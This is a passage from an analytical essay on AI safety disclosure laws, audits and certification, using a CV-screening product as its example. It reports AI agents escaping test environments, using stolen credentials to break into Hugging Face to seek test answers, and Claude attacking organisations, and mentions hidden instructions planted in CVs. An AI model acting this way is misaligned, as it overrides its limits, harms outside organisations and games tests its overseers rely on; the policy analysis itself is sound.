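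Long sessions can have a similar effect. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that when a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the software may cut the safety instructions at the beginning. If the vendor feeds several hundred CVs into one session, an instruction to ignore applicants' ages might be cut before the model reaches the last CV.

The second model helps less if it tends to miss the same doctored CVs as the first, and *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) cites evidence that errors are strongly correlated across language models. Suppose each model misses 5% of doctored CVs. The product would miss only 0.25% if the models' errors were independent, but 2.5% if the second model missed half of the CVs that the first one missed.

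The developer couldn't have known any of this, because it doesn't know what each vendor builds. The vendor could have found out most of it by putting the same 1,500 CVs through the whole product. If customers can switch five features on or off, testing all 32 combinations would cost about €2,900 plus staff time, at the earlier estimate of €90 per retest, so a vendor has little excuse for testing only the default settings.

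Memory is harder to test because every employer's notes are different. The vendor could state in its entry that it tested all 32 combinations of features with an empty memory, but did not test with stored recruiter notes. The employer could then test this itself by ranking the same 50 CVs with and without its stored notes, and asking the vendor about any large differences.

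## Laws that require developers to publish safety statements

A vendor can choose whether to disclose that it never tested its product with stored recruiter notes, but the largest AI developers have less choice about some of their safety statements. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish a plan for managing the most serious risks of their models, follow that plan, and report on each new model when they release it. New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. Under the EU's rules, more of the information goes to regulators and to companies that build on a model. Legislators designed these laws mainly to prevent disasters, so an employer that screens CVs will find little about selection rates in the required documents.

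### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including any further training by the developer. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which train such models and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to publish a frontier framework on its website and comply with it.

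The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds when one does, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. The developer must review its framework every year. It can weaken its commitments, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days.

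The frameworks cover only *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A CV-screening product that unfairly rejected 100,000 people would meet none of these conditions.

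The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all this in its system card.

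Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without company names, so the CV vendor could learn that incidents had happened but not whether Model M was involved.

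A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones, so it seems that a smaller company could break the ban without risking a fine under this Act.

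Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its own safety framework, so evidence is most likely to come from its staff. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

### New York and Illinois

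New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its publication duties, redaction rules and thresholds are almost the same as California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Unlike California's law, it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, which gives the state slightly more room to object to a vague framework.

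According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 cut the Act's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the Act doesn't include California's protections for employees who report violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' disclosure statements, can make rules, and may consider further publication requirements. It could in principle ask for more useful test results, provided that they served the Act's purpose.

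Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the Act starts the framework duty in 2028 but gives no separate date for transparency reports, which suggests that they start in 2027. Illinois will also require annual outside audits.

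The Illinois law requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make the claims easier to verify. If every developer used the same fields, a registrar could import the summaries automatically and flag any figure that changed between versions. However, the Act doesn't prescribe the fields, so summaries from different developers may be impossible to compare.

New York and Illinois both state that their laws create no private right to sue. All three states leave other legal rights alone, so a vendor that lost money because of a false statement could still bring a claim under its contract or for misrepresentation.

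### EU duties for general-purpose models

The EU's threshold is a thousandth of the American one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A vendor that fine-tunes Model M takes on a model provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training on 10,000 old applications would use far less than that.

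The vendor benefits most from the developer's duty to document its model for downstream providers, the companies that build on it. The documentation must give them enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII of the AI Act lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, the maximum input size, and information about the training and test data. Knowing the maximum input size would help the vendor avoid a long session in which the software cuts off the instruction to ignore applicants' ages.

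Annex XII doesn't require test results. Developers of models with systemic risk must describe their evaluations and results in separate documents, which they keep for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The vendor could therefore receive complete and accurate documentation for Model M without learning how often hidden instructions succeed. The developer can also withhold trade secrets. If it releases its model under a free and open licence with public weights, it doesn't have to prepare the Annex XII documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

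Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test the models, including by attacking them. The computing threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of the American figure, so these rules cover some models that the American laws don't.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign its transparency chapter fill in a standard form and promise to answer downstream providers' requests for information within 14 days in normal circumstances. Those that sign the safety and security chapter send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial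 information. When the code opened, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta declined to sign, so whether a downstream provider is covered by the 14-day promise depends on whose model it uses.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
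| Threshold for the heaviest duties | More than $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
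| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU penalty would be $300 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation would be less than an hour of the developer's revenue, although a court could find several violations.

The EU's AI Act gives nobody a right to damages from a model's developer, but a downstream provider can complain to the AI Office about a developer's breach of the rules. The complaint must state the relevant facts and explain which provisions the provider thinks the developer breached. The CV vendor could complain if Model M's developer refused to send its documentation. The employer, as a deployer, doesn't have this right.

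### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 appears to have come in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its frontier framework at launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

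According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at a certain level against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the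 advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty appears to have followed.

The case would have raised a question that SB 53 leaves open. The law's good-faith exception covers false statements but not failure to comply with a framework. If OpenAI had honestly misread its own framework, it would have a defence to the charge that it misled people about compliance but, on the face of the text, not to the charge that it broke the framework. A court would first have to decide what the disputed sentence meant, and if the sentence was ambiguous, it might well adopt the meaning OpenAI intended. A vendor that read the framework before the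 launch couldn't have known which meaning OpenAI intended.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

A more serious event in July 2026 fell outside SB 53. During a test, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in a service inside the company's research network and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED, OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

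The attack didn't trigger the California law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. The Act's definitions probably explain why. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack.

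California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Much of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns what OpenAI told people about its testing, which makes it a useful test of what counts as a misleading safety statement.

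The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. But it says that before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were OpenAI's own reports, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

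The lawsuit makes two claims under laws much older than SB 53. The first is that OpenAI made misleading statements and let its agents enter other organisations' systems, breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

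Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves at trial. At that rate, 400 violations would total $1 million, which is SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The way the court counts violations could matter more than the rate. If it counted each of 10,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million per defendant.

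OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times). No court has ruled on whether OpenAI misled anyone or created a nuisance.

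The Unfair Competition Law is more useful to downstream users than SB 53 in one respect, because it isn't limited to catastrophic risk or large developers. It would cover a false claim by the CV vendor about its selection rates. People who have lost money or property because of an unfair practice can also sue under it themselves, although they can recover only what the company took from them, not damages for other losses.

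### Florida's lawsuit and federal deception law

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The lawsuit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot by November, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI says it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

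The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy when it wasn't. Some of the statements it quotes would be hard to disprove. For example, OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" sets no test that the company could fail. The state's argument is stronger where it says that advertisements showed ChatGPT diagnosing crop problems and helping with healthcare but didn't disclose that it makes mistakes.

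Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable has limits too. Florida cites a study in which AI assistants, including ChatGPT, misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. That figure isn't specific to ChatGPT, and it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gets a farm's records wrong. The employer has the same problem when it tries to disprove a declaration about CVs with a test of something else.

Florida brought its case entirely under state law and disclaimed any federal claim, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act also covers such statements. It bans deceptive commercial practices, and the FTC considers it deceptive to make an objective claim without a reasonable basis. If a company claims zero bias, as IntelliVision did, the agency can therefore act on the ground that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, without measuring the product's bias.

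Section 5 of the FTC Act has no threshold for computing power, and it applies to the CV vendor as well as to OpenAI. But only the FTC can enforce it, so neither the employer nor the applicant could sue under it. A company's first offence usually leads to an order about its future conduct, and fines follow only if it breaks the order.

### The EU inquiries

Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have left their test environments. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during security tests, after its testing partner Irregular mistakenly gave the model real internet access. The attacks used fairly simple methods such as guessing weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

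The European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or in January if the decision slipped. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is still assessing the replies.

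Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and this duty would mean little if the exemption covered everything a developer does before release. Neither company had released all the models involved, however, and a court might hold that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market.

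The Commission's case would concern how the companies assessed and managed risk, and the Commission wouldn't need to show that they misled customers. The Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model, although the Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. A public statement that misled EU customers would usually fall under national advertising and consumer protection laws.

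### What reaches the vendor and the employer

Suppose the developer of Model M is large enough for all four laws. The vendor can look up the languages and intended uses in the transparency report before building anything. If Polish isn't listed, or the developer forbids the use of its model in hiring, the vendor can find out in a few minutes. It can then ask for the EU documentation, check the maximum input size, and pass on what it learns. The employer has no right to that documentation, so it should ask for a copy in its contract with the vendor.

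The developer's framework is less relevant to an employer, but it still matters. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. If applicants' data passes through a developer's servers, the employer has good reason to care whether the developer can control its models, even if nobody uses them to build a weapon.

The law firm Thompson Coburn advises companies to include transparency reports, audit summaries and incident disclosures in their checks on AI vendors. A large bank could do that, but an employer with 200 staff would do better to ask the vendor which model it uses and whether the developer has published the required report, since the incident reports are confidential.

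None of these laws requires the developer to publish how often hidden instructions succeed. Many developers publish such figures voluntarily, often in the same system card as the mandatory report, which can mislead readers about the figures' legal weight. Suppose Model M's card contained two false statements, one about its ability to help make a biological weapon and one about hidden instructions in CVs. The first could cost the developer $1 million under SB 53. The second wouldn't break that law, because an inflated CV score isn't a catastrophic risk, though the state could still sue over it under the Unfair Competition Law. The developer wouldn't have to tell the vendor in the card which protection applied to each statement.

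None of the four laws covers the vendor's own claim about men and women, because the vendor hasn't trained a frontier model or any other general-purpose model. Until the EU's rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027, the employer's main public protection against a false claim like this is ordinary law on deception and discrimination.

Legislators could close part of the gap by extending the ban on false statements to every safety figure in any document a developer publishes to comply with the law. The good-faith exception would still protect honest mistakes. But developers might then remove the voluntary figures from their system cards, including the ones the vendor needs most.

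## Audits and certificates

Extending the ban on false statements would deter developers only if someone outside the company could detect false statements. Nearly every declaration in the CV example relies on the maker's own tests. An outsider could repeat those tests, read the maker's records of them, or just confirm that the maker followed its own procedures. An employer would learn far more from a repeated test than from a check on procedures, but a seller could call either one an independent audit.

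A vendor that makes its own declaration knows its product better than an outside assessor would and can test a new version the day it is ready, but it also wants to sell the product. An outside assessor is slower and more expensive, and may be no more candid if it depends on the vendor for future work. The EU uses both methods, and the choice between them depends mostly on what the system is for.

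### The EU's two routes

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the AI Act, the vendor assesses itself. It checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) meets the Act's rules. It compares the product's technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. It also confirms that it built the product and monitors it as the documentation describes. If the vendor is satisfied, it signs the declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

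Recruitment systems take this route, so a CE mark on the CV product records the vendor's own judgment. The employer can tell from the mark, because if a notified body took part, the provider has to add that body's identification number after the letters.

Annex VII brings in a notified body, which the provider chooses. Among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need it. Even their providers may use Annex VI if they have fully applied *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The CV vendor can use that presumption too, but it would apply to the Act's requirements, not to the declared gap of two percentage points between men and women. If a standard required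 vendors to measure bias but set no maximum, a vendor with a large gap could still claim the presumption.

Under Annex VII, the notified body's access grows as its doubts do:

| What the notified body may inspect | When |
|---|---|
| The quality management system | Before approval, then in periodic audits, which can include visits to the provider's premises |
| The technical documentation, with its test reports | Always |
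| Training, validation and test data | Where relevant, and only as far as the task requires |
| Further evidence and new tests | If the documentation isn't enough; the body must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it |
| The trained model and its parameters | On a reasoned request, after other reasonable ways of checking have failed |

The last row would be hard to apply to a product like the CV screener. Only the developer has Model M's parameters, so the notified body would need the developer's cooperation as well as the vendor's.

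If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the provider and the system and gives the examination's conclusions and any conditions on the certificate's validity. The certificate must contain enough information for others to evaluate whether the system conforms. The provider must go back to the same body before making a change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

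A certificate for a system on the high-risk list lasts at most four years, and one for AI inside a product with its own EU safety rules lasts at most five. The notified body can renew either certificate after a new assessment, and can suspend, restrict or withdraw it earlier if the system stops meeting the requirements. If a claim about hidden instructions has a 2% chance of becoming wrong each month, as assumed earlier, there is a 62% chance that it would be wrong by the time a four-year certificate expired.

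The Commission can move recruitment to the Annex VII route by delegated act, without a new act of Parliament. The employer would then have a notified body's certificate as well as the vendor's own declaration, and the assessment would probably catch vendors that had never run a test. The certificate wouldn't necessarily include a selection rate, since the notified body would certify compliance with requirements such as "an appropriate level of accuracy".

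### Illinois: did the developer follow its plan?

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results.

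The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, which also covers the methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law gives the auditor access to all necessary materials, subject to the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The state doesn't get the same access, because the developer decides what to redact before it sends the report to officials, and nothing in the law expressly lets them see the original. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, so a court could probably still obtain it in a lawsuit.

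Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it covers compliance with the Act's obligations. DLA Piper, quoting the statute, writes that it covers only the section on frontier frameworks. If DLA Piper is right, the auditor doesn't have to check the transparency reports, where the developer summarises its test results.

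An auditor judges whether the company did what it said it would do. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new version of Model M before release, then releases 40 versions in a year and skips the test for two. An auditor who samples ten versions will miss both omissions about 56% of the time, so the auditor should check all 40 test logs, which wouldn't take long. This check is useful and much easier than testing the model. But if the developer wrote a weak test into its framework and ran it on all 40 versions, it would pass the audit even if anyone could trick the model.

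New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of the system itself. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. If the CV product passed 20% of men and 15% of women, the published ratio would be 0.75. An applicant could compare that with another vendor's ratio, but would learn nothing about hiring from reading in an Illinois summary that Model M's developer had "substantially complied."

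### The FRONTIER Act: is the plan good enough?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

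The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any material limit on that access. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the text before officials read it. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. A four-year EU certificate has no equally quick way of reporting such a change.

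Developers could redact the public version, but federal officials and participating state attorneys general could have a redaction reviewed. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The standard itself is less precise, because safeguards would be acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two careful verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much good a model will do. A model that promised enormous medical benefits could pass at a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. King, who supports the bill, likes that it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, an advocacy group, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods. Competition could also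 reward the verifier that is easiest to satisfy, and the threat of losing a licence would have to outweigh that incentive.

Even a rigorous verifier would examine only the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so its approval would not cover either declaration in the CV example.

The bill, H.R. 9925, is still in committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. But after the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, began reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan would probably have to introduce the new version as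 a new bill.

Much of the disagreement concerns state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, though Illinois could argue that a law it passed in 2026 isn't "new". If the clause did override the Illinois law, there could be a gap before federal audits begin, because they would start a year after enactment and the bill sets no such delay for the clause.

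Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for overriding state law and providing no route for whistleblowers. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict. To avoid duplication, Illinois lets developers meet the state's duties by complying with a federal regime that it has designated as equivalent, but only if that regime includes independent audits.

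The employer would keep most of its current protection. The bill as introduced leaves in place general consumer protection laws, civil rights laws, and state rules on how companies use AI.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until these laws take effect, outside checks depend on what developers allow. The best-documented example concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold at doubling, and the company had updated that threshold since its previous risk report.

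The research group METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The word "plausible" fits the numbers. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year came with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.2. Research would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without the extra help, which is short of double. At the top of METR's range, the figure would be about 2.1. AI was already helping a year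 earlier, which would push both figures up. Honest people could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the line, and a register would need to record how the company measures the speed-up.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The review cited research on how hard it is to get reliable answers from such staff surveys, and argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do the research entirely by itself.

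METR learned much more in the autumn because Anthropic let it see much more. Three of its 2026 reviews show how much "reviewed by METR" can vary:

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Tests over 10 business days, among other evidence | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version |
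| October: the misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact; made no redactions |
| November: the automated-research section, with a companion study | 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews | Could redact anything non-public; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The September summary appears in the system card for Opus 5.5, where a vendor might take it for a safety certificate. METR (2026) states in the summary that the work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and doesn't assess the model's alignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

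For the November study, METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors but a weaker one for keeping it from a regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could ask for the unredacted report.

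Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR still relies on the companies' cooperation, whereas bank examiners are much more independent. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but it could presumably end the arrangement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Donations can fund evaluations of a few large developers but probably not of 1,000 vendors of hiring software, so somebody would have to pay for those audits.

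### Who should pay the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required certain plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In 2009, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan began a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator.

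About half the plants, picked at random, had auditors assigned to them at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate technical team later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of every 93 plants with a clean report were breaking the limit, so a clean report would have lowered an inspector's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

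Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest ones polluted less. Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much of these effects came from the central payment and how much from the repeat measurements.

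Illinois bans payments to auditors that depend on the result, but this wouldn't have fixed the problem in Gujarat, where auditors could expect to lose a client after a bad report. Under the Illinois law the developer still chooses the auditor, and there are so few large frontier developers that losing one could take away a large share of an auditor's business. The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to later regulations, which could require the government to assign verifiers and pay them from fees it collects from developers. As introduced, though, the bill has each developer hire its own verifier.

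A register could copy the Gujarat design more easily. Vendors would pay the registrar, which would assign an accredited laboratory at random and have a second laboratory repeat one test in ten. If a laboratory filed ten flattering reports in a year, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them would be retested. The method suits declarations like the 0.2% figure for Model M, because a second laboratory can run the same kind of test and compare results. It suits framework audits less well, because two honest auditors might disagree about "substantial compliance".

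### Suing the certifier

An auditor might also take more care if the people who relied on its work could sue. European courts spent years considering whether they could after the collapse of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants, which carried a CE mark. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland, acting as notified body, had approved PIP's quality system.

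TÜV assessed PIP's procedures and paperwork but did not certify each batch of gel. Between 1998 and 2008 it inspected PIP's premises eight times, always with advance notice. It never examined the business records, which might have shown how little approved gel PIP was buying, and never ordered tests on the implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She had no contract with it, so the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the certifier's duties were. In February 2017 the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court added that the rules on notified bodies aimed to protect patients, but that national law determined when a patient could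 claim damages.

Schmitt lost in Germany later that year because it had not been shown that TÜV had reason to be suspicious. In 2020, in a health insurer's case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that the rules on notified bodies' duties protect patients directly, so a certifier that culpably breaks them can owe damages. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. A woman's chances of winning a claim over the same certificate depended on where she sued and on what the court thought TÜV should have noticed.

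People who rely on an AI certificate would face similar obstacles. Besides showing that the certificate was wrong, they would have to prove that the certifier owed them a duty, that it skipped a step its own rules required, and that this step would have exposed the fault. The last point could be especially hard to prove in AI, since a notified body that had tested for hidden instructions might still have missed the one that worked.

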